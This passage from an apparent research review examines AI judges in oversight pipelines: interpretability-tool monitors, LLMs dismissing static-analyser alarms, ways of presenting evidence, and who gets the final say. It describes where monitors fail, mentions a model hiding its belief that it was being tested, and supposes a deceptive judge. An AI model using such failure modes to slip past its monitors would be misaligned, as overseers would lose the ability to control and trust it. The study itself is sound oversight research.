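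A predictor agent read such a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers had already run every edit. They counted the behaviour as changed if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and unchanged if it moved by at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words.

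None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, so it was not ignoring them, but some answers got better and others got worse by about as much. An overseer who counted tool calls, or verdicts that changed after a call, would have concluded that the tools were working.

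The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection, which it could do from the transcript.

Three months earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) had reported that agents using the same kind of tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool also helped Anthropic, before it released Claude Opus 4.6, find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the later result doesn't come from people hostile to the method. The tasks differ in how much the tool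 can add to the transcript. A belief that the model never states is missing from the transcript, so a tool that reveals it adds information. In the prediction task, the transcript often held as much useful information as the tool did.

### Internal evidence in audit reports

A judge can also cite a tool's output without letting it affect the judgment. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. For each passage, ten conditions differed only in the supporting evidence, giving 600 reports. Some evidence came from the text, such as selected quotations, and some described the activations of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. As a control, one condition used activation evidence from a different passage.

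Human reviewers scored the reports in four of the conditions from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the text | 3.9 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 10.1 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Both | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 9.7 | lower | – | – |

Internal evidence more than doubled the number of citations, but irrelevant internal evidence increased it almost as much. The writer cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder labels when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one. In the control, where the evidence was irrelevant, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The writer could read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion but cited unrelated evidence for it. Only three of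 those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

Combining both kinds of evidence raised the usefulness score from 4.68 to 4.92, but the combined package also had seven times as many items as the text-only one. The misuse scores slightly exaggerate the contrast, since the reviewers mainly looked for misuse of internal evidence and the text-only reports had none to misuse. It is also unclear why a small model's activations should help anyone interpret a law. But the control is easy to copy. If a judge cites a report from the wrong case as readily as one from the right case, its citations aren't evidence that it used the tool.

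Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that put a model's activations into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explains why the company's interpretability team wants monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

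That seems right on this evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools where the transcript was already informative, but a production monitor is most needed where the transcript leaves something out. Their result is still a reason for caution when passing such descriptions to a judge, because a fluent description can change a verdict without making it more accurate.

### Dismissing a static analyser's alarms

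Override is easiest to study in software security, where static analysers raise so many false alarms that developers have started asking language models to dismiss them. The judge's only task here is to decide which of the tool's reports to reject. *Trusting the Tool* found that judges check alarms more readily than assurances that nothing is wrong.

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms from an analyser that Tencent built for its own code. Reviewers had found 328 of them false and 105 real. People took 10 to 20 minutes to check each alarm, while a model took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents. In the best method, static analysis extracted conditions from the code, and a model used them to work out whether the program could ever reach the reported fault. This method removed 94–98% of the false alarms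 with four different models.

It also dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs. With GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus 4, it dismissed about 13 more false alarms and about 13 more real bugs, so only about half of the additional dismissals were correct. Overall accuracy does not show such losses. One older classifier in the study was 76% accurate because it dismissed every alarm.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave the same kind of task to coding agents, which can open other files and run commands. They first used a benchmark of small Java programs, where at least one of four analysers had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best agent, SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%. But on the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 real faults.

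The table also includes their results on alarms from real projects. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a dismissal, which is the share of false alarms dismissed divided by the share of real faults dismissed.

| Alarms | Judge | False alarms dismissed | Real faults dismissed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Best method, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% | 8 |
| Tencent | Best method, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% | 4 |
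| Java benchmark | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% | 4 |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 11% | 6 |
| Recent C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% | 27 |

The GPT-5 agent removed the largest share of false alarms in the real Java projects, 93%, but it did so partly by dismissing 12 of 18 real faults. Judged on the 93% alone, it would have looked like the best choice. The figures for real projects are rough because each is based on about 50 alarms, and the ratio of 27 depends on a single lost fault. The labels are also uncertain, since the two people who labelled the C and C++ alarms at first disagreed on seven of 50. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose fewer faults.

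### When an override is right

In the good overrides, the judge found and checked a specific fact that the analyser's method ignores. In one of the Java programs, the code stores a user's input in a table under one key, then reads a harmless value from another key and runs it as part of a command. Two analysers flagged the program because untrusted data entered the table and a value later came out, but they didn't keep track of the keys. In another program, a dangerous branch looked reachable, but the judge calculated that $7 \times 18 + 106$ is 232, so the condition that avoids the branch always holds.

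Finding such facts seems to depend on investigating step by step. The full agent recognised 95% of the false C and C++ alarms. When Xiong and Zhang put all the files the agent had opened into a single prompt, the same model recognised 36%, no more than with the flagged file alone. When they stopped the agent from opening any file but the flagged one, it answered "unknown" in 26 cases it had previously got right. Answering "unknown" is reasonable when evidence is missing, and a scoring scheme shouldn't count it as an override.

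Three kinds of fault, including weak encryption and weak hashing, account for 271 of the 314 real faults that SWE-agent dismissed when it overrode the analyser. It dismissed 77% of the real cases of weak encryption and 84% of those of weak hashing, but only 2% of real command injections, where an attacker's input ends up in a system command. The agent sometimes assumed protections that weren't there. In other cases it treated the alarm as a matter of good practice, although the analyser had correctly reported that the program used a weak algorithm.

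DeepSeek's model drifted in the other direction. It correctly dismissed 145 false alarms when it read the alarm and the file in a single prompt, but upheld them when it worked as an agent. As an agent, it had more room to explore, so it found other possible weaknesses, such as error messages that reveal too much, and reported those instead. An overseer should therefore have the judge state separately whether the tool's claim is true and whether it matters. A judge that accepts that all the tests passed but rejects the conclusion "this session is fine" has not overridden the test suite.

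### Scoring overrides against the tool's error rate

Whether overrides are usually right depends on the tool as much as on the judge. Let $\phi$ be the share of the tool's alarms that are false, $h$ the share of false alarms that the judge dismisses, and $m$ the share of real ones that it dismisses. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a dismissed alarm was false are

$$\frac{\phi}{1-\phi} \times \frac{h}{m}$$

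For the Tencent alarms with Claude Opus 4, $\phi$ is 76% and $h/m$ is about 8, so the odds are about 24 to 1 and 96% of the dismissals are right. If the same judge reviewed better or worse tools and kept the same $h$ and $m$, the result would change a great deal:

| Share of the tool's alarms that are false | Share of dismissals that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% |
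| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 7% |

A high share of correct dismissals may therefore only show that the tool is poor. The ratio $h/m$ is a fairer score for the judge, because a judge that dismisses alarms at random gets 1 whatever the tool's error rate. SWE-agent's ratio is 4 overall but about 41 on command injection. On weak hashing it can't exceed 1.2, even if the agent dismissed every false alarm, so a dismissal there is almost no evidence that the alarm is false.

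The odds also show whether to act on a dismissal. If missing a real fault is 20 times as serious as reviewing a false alarm, odds of 24 to 1 are just high enough to justify closing the case without a review. If it is 500 times as serious, as in the earlier example of bad sessions, those odds are far too low. The judge would then need stronger evidence than its usual dismissal provides, such as a calculation that a person or program can repeat.

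An overseer can start by comparing the judge's dismissal rate with the tool's known false-alarm rate, which requires no new labels. If 76% of a tool's alarms are false and the judge dismisses 80% of all alarms, then at least 4% of all alarms must be real faults that the judge dismissed. GPT-4o dismissed about 80% of the Tencent alarms, which implies that it dismissed at least 19 real bugs. The actual number was about 26. Matching rates don't show that a judge is reliable, because one that dismisses exactly 76% of alarms could still be dismissing real faults.

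To measure $m$ properly, the overseer needs real faults, which it can plant, as in tests of a detector. It again needs at least 59 planted faults to show that $m$ is below about 5%. It also needs a separate set for each kind of alarm that the judge may dismiss, because a test with 59 command injections would not have revealed SWE-agent's trouble with weak hashing.

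## Presenting evidence and deciding who has the last word

If tests show that a judge relies too heavily on its tools or dismisses them too readily, the developer can present the tools' reports differently or limit what the judge's verdict decides. Many prompt changes look promising in a first experiment, but fewer also do well in a second.

### Eight ways to present the same notes

*Trusting the Tool*, in which judges audited functions alongside true or false notes from a static analyser, compared eight ways of presenting those notes with simply listing them. The last column shows how each presentation changed the share of flaws deepseek-chat found when a note falsely marked a missing check as present.

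| Strategy | What changes | Change in flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | The judge must quote the relevant code before relying on a note | +11 points |
| Alarms only | The judge sees no assurances | No effect |
| Reframe | Each assurance becomes a claim "to verify" | +18 |
| Provenance | The text of each cited line appears beside the note | No effect |
| Verify | A separate call checks every claim, and the judge doesn't see the refuted ones | +6 |
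| Verify and show | The judge also sees the refuted claims, under a heading that says the code contradicts them | +13 |
| Commit first | The judge gives a verdict before seeing the notes, then reconsiders | +5 |
| Commit and verify | The judge commits first, then sees the notes from "verify and show" | +6 |

Liu and Gao tested the first four strategies on their main set of functions and the last four on a different set, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable.

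On 83 functions, reframing gained 16 correct verdicts and lost one. Chance would rarely produce that, even after correcting for the comparison of four strategies (p = 0.001). On 66 new functions it gained ten and lost five, which could easily be chance. The best of four results tends to be a lucky one. The second test doesn't show that reframing is useless, though. The gain was 8 points (95% interval roughly −4 to +19), and the judge deferred less on these functions, so there was less to recover.

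After this, Liu and Gao chose a strategy, "verify and show", on one set of functions and tested it once on another. On 141 vulnerable functions from the new set, it raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and the model found no fewer flaws when the notes were true. With qwen-plus, the strategy raised the share from 78% to 84% but lowered it by 5 points when the notes were true, and both changes could be chance.

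The failure of "alarms only" suggests why showing the refuted claims helps. In this experiment, each false assurance replaced a true warning that a check was missing, so deleting the assurance still left the judge without the warning. Telling the judge that the code contradicts the assurance restores the warning, and judges check alarms more readily than assurances. If this is right, some of the loss that looked like deference came from the missing warning, not from belief in the assurance.

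Separate checking doubles the number of model calls, although the extra call is short. It can also discard good evidence. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check individual claims, it wrongly rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings but hardly any of its true assurances. A developer could therefore reasonably check only the assurances separately, though nobody seems to have tested this.

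Having the judge commit to a verdict before reading the notes was the only strategy that made true notes useful. It raised accuracy by 5 points when the judge saw everything the analyser reported. The notes can't anchor the first verdict, and the judge is then told to change it only if a note it has confirmed in the code gives a concrete reason. This requires a second turn. Liu and Gao didn't repeat the test on new functions, so the gain could shrink, as the gain from reframing did.

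### Instructions to compare, verify or ignore

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models whose tools returned false content. The table shows how often that content reached the final answer. Accuracy when the tool output was correct is in brackets.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries by another model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% (94%) | 39% (68%) | 40% (100%) |
| Compare the output with what you know | 68% (91%) | 29% (64%) | 31% (100%) |
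| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70% (94%) | 35% (70%) | 30% (100%) |
| Disclose conflicts to the user | 72% (93%) | 38% (66%) | 39% (100%) |

Asking for a comparison made models doubt good search results and summaries as well as bad ones. Asking them to verify did not have this effect, but it helped only modestly. This may be because the researchers had assigned one false answer to each search question, so another search would tend to return the same answer. Checking against an independent source might work better.

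Training helped even less. The best method cut adoption of false search results by 4.7 points in one model but lowered accuracy on true ones by 1.7 points. Probes on three open models were more promising. They separated correct code output from corrupted output almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.993), although the models themselves often adopted the corrupted output. A system could use such a probe to decide when a report needs a separate check. The probe would first need testing on other kinds of error, because the researchers corrupted every result by the same method.

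Telling a judge to ignore something does not always work. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and labels. When it reviewed messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, this instruction kept its accuracy at 74% with or without an invented wrong label. When it rated a summary, the earlier score still lowered its rating by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

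Leaving out the earlier label is more dependable, so a prompt shouldn't include one unless the judge needs it. GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 23% of the classifier's mistakes when it saw the old label and 30% when it didn't.

### A record with gaps

Omissions can mislead a judge even if everything a tool reports is true. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with the numbered documents that define Internet standards. A newer document may replace an older one or only update it, leaving the older one in force. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still current.

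Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but nothing in the abstracts stated that one replaced the other. It could also see a line from a record of replacements. With a complete record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force".

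The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught. The number in brackets is how many false alarms that judge raised on 48 citations of documents that a newer document had only updated.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Line headed "unverified note" | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
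| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

The judges stopped catching errors they could infer from the documents in front of them, and usually passed the answer without objection. A second random choice of deletions produced similar losses. "No replacement recorded" was literally true, but it hardly helped. A static analyser's "no issues found" has the same form, so it may also discourage a judge from looking for errors.

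Warnings restored most of the lost catches for three judges but also brought back their false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other. In a follow-up, judges could report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations and the others for at most three, so the original reply format had kept Gemini from reporting some of the conflicts it detected.

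How much weight to give "in force" depends on how often the record misses replacements. Suppose a record never lists a current document as replaced, but misses a share $m$ of replacements. It is then $1/m$ times as likely to list a current document as "in force" as it is a replaced one. Here $m$ was one half, so the line should only have doubled the odds that a document was current. If the record missed 2% of replacements, the line would multiply those odds by 50.

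Whether to add a warning also depends on the base rate. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 citations are outdated, the record misses ten of those, and another 1,000 point to documents that a newer one has only updated. At GPT-5.5's rates, the warning would catch about six more outdated citations and add 167 false alarms.

### What to show the judge

A developer can show the judge a score, the tool's error rate, the material behind the tool's finding, or the range of cases for which the tool is valid. Researchers have tested all but the last, and showing the material behind the finding had the clearest benefit.

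Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges look for errors in generated text with and without the source it was based on. On one benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, the judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The judges' prices differed more than tenfold, but even the most expensive one couldn't make up for a missing source. In another test, showing only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the detection rate achieved with the full source. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer.

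Giving a judge more material can make it less precise. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained by showing the article, perhaps because judges treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. The useful addition to a probe's alarm is therefore probably the passage that triggered it, with just enough context to interpret it. The "provenance" strategy for code may have failed because the judge already had the whole function, so the quoted lines added no information.

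Judges can also resist an error well when they have the correct material. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as court judges received the correct record and a lawyer's argument with a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, although they may have remembered some of the cases instead of checking the record. They openly corrected the lawyer in 9% of rulings, and in 25% when the prompt stated their obligation to do so. Explicit corrections are worth requesting in an oversight system because the developer can use them to identify which tool to repair.

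A bare score gives the judge little to check, and in the cryptocurrency monitor the judge largely copied it. Adding the tool's error rate sounds like the obvious remedy, but the evidence is discouraging. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider them. The models adopted the false content 74% of the time when the label was 0.95 and 72% when it was 0.10. If those numbers are the chance that a result is right, and the wrong answers are equally varied in both cases, the first result deserves 171 times as much weight as the second:

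$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.10/0.90} = 171$$

The labels "High" and "Low" made slightly more difference, at 75% and 70%. It therefore seems safer to do the arithmetic in code than to rely on a judge for it. For example, code could calculate that 8% of past alarms of this kind were real, then provide that figure to the judge or use it to determine whether the case needs more review.

None of these studies tested whether judges consider a tool's range of validity. The results for reliability labels suggest that the label "outside tested range" might affect a judge more than a list of tested lengths and languages, but probably not enough. Code that detects an unfamiliar input can withhold the tool's assurance, so the judge doesn't have to discount it.

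### Proposing a verdict and authorising it

Better evidence may not improve the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that decided whether the evidence on a factual claim supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Four recent models answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21–48% of the claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, even though the prompt defined conflicting evidence in detail and gave three examples.

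Two of the models could usually detect the conflict when Xu asked them, in a fresh session, only whether the evidence supported both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra detected it for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had earlier taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45.

Xu therefore has the judge propose a verdict and a separate controller decide whether the system may act on it. If the controller refuses, the case enters a "no commit" state, and the developer decides whether that means asking a person, gathering more evidence or waiting.

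Xu's example controller has two steps. Another model splits the claim into parts and labels the evidence for each, and if any part has mixed evidence, the controller changes "supports" or "refutes" to "conflicting". The controller then withholds any remaining "supports" or "refutes" verdict if the judges' average confidence is below a threshold. The table compares several rules for a panel of three older judges:

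| Rule | Conflicting claims on which the system took a side | One-sided claims answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 18.7% | 78% |
| One vote for "conflicting" is enough to prevent taking a side | 10.0% | 67% |
| Average confidence must reach 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Mixed evidence vetoes the verdict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Veto and confidence threshold together | 6.0% | 56% |

Three quite different rules had almost the same tradeoff between preventing errors and answering often. Combining the veto and the threshold prevented more errors, but mostly because the system answered less often. When Xu compared the combination with the threshold alone at equal numbers of answers, which did better depended on the settings.

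Neither the mixed-evidence check nor the panel's stated confidence is reliable enough to settle the final decision. The check flagged 13 of the 28 claims on which the panel wrongly took a side and 21 of 100 one-sided claims, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it correctly did so. Stated confidence is a poor basis for decisions elsewhere too. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests models on brain scans, cites audits in which average confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

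Xu's error rates also depend on the benchmark's labels. When two people reviewed a trial set of 20 claims, they never independently marked the same claim as conflicting. The case for a separate controller doesn't depend on the exact rates, but the controller needs something better than these two signals.

### One disagreement under four rules

Suppose that in the session with the deleted test, a tool raises an alarm because the number of tests fell from 42 to 41. The judge reads the transcript and would clear the session, because it concludes that the deletion was a legitimate part of removing a feature.

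The right response to such a disagreement depends on how often the session is actually bad. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad. The tool raises an alarm in 90% of the bad sessions and 5% of the harmless ones, the judge flags 80% and 2%, and their errors are independent. The judge then rejects the tool's alarm in 18 bad sessions and 485 harmless ones.

| Who decides | What happens to this session | Bad sessions let through | Harmless sessions blocked | Sessions for people to review |
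|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | It goes ahead | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed rule | It depends on the threshold | 18 or 0 | 0 or 485 | 0 |
| The tool, through a veto | The system blocks it | 0 | 485 | 0 |
| A person | It waits for review | 0, if the reviewer makes no mistakes | 0 | 503 |

A fixed rule treats all 503 sessions alike, because the pair of reports is the same in each. About 3.6% of the sessions are bad, so the rule should block them all if letting a bad session through is more than 27 times as serious as blocking a harmless one. The rule is predictable and easy to audit, but it can't take into account that the agent was removing a feature in this session.

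Sending the disagreements to people gives the best outcomes but takes 84 hours at ten minutes each. Having people also review the sessions that only the judge flags adds 196 sessions and 33 hours. Reviewers need the transcript and the list of deleted tests as well as the two verdicts, since people defer to automated advice too.

Letting the judge propose clearing a session but not authorise it could save most of that time. The judge must give a reason that a program can check, such as that the code the deleted test covered no longer exists. If the program confirms the reason, the session goes ahead. Otherwise, a person decides. Suppose the program confirms the reason in 400 of the harmless sessions and one of the bad ones, in which the agent wrongly deleted a working feature along with its test. People then review 102 sessions, which takes 17 hours. The judge can't clear a session with a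 persuasive explanation alone, but legitimate exceptions can still get through.

### When a veto is safer

Giving a tool a veto makes sense when its alarms are reliable, the harm it guards against is hard to undo, and a mistaken block does little damage. A force-push is a good example, since lost history may be impossible to recover and asking the user takes a few seconds. A veto is also safer when the judge might be deceptive, since the judge can't override it.

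Some evidence suggests that a judge's objections deserve more authority than its approvals. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a judge with chess tools checked commentary on games. Experts agreed with 83–94% of its objections but only 14–57% of its approvals. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports similar leniency in judges, which reliably accept good answers but often fail to reject bad ones. Letting a minority of judges veto an approval only partly corrected this, because a veto can't help when no judge objects. The paper instead uses labelled cases to estimate the leniency and correct for it.

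If nobody can overrule a tool's veto, the tool's errors are final. Suppose the project blocks any change that reduces the number of tests and any change that fails a test. An agent that correctly removes a feature can't keep the obsolete test, which would now fail, and can't delete it either. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they block every legitimate removal of a tested feature. A better judge wouldn't help because it has no authority, so the project needs a person who can grant exceptions.

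Even when the tool has a veto, the judge can read a sample of the blocked sessions so that the developer can track how often the two disagree. A sudden rise in disagreement may mean that the tool is receiving a kind of traffic it wasn't tested on. In the example, if the tool's false positive rate rose from 5% to 20%, the veto would block 1,980 harmless sessions instead of 495.

A tool also makes the final decision when any case it doesn't flag is cleared without further review, as in a cascade. In the example, the tool misses ten bad sessions, eight of which the judge would flag. All ten would get through if the judge couldn't overrule the tool. It is therefore reasonable for most oversight systems to treat some alarms as final but let the judge flag cases the tool has cleared.
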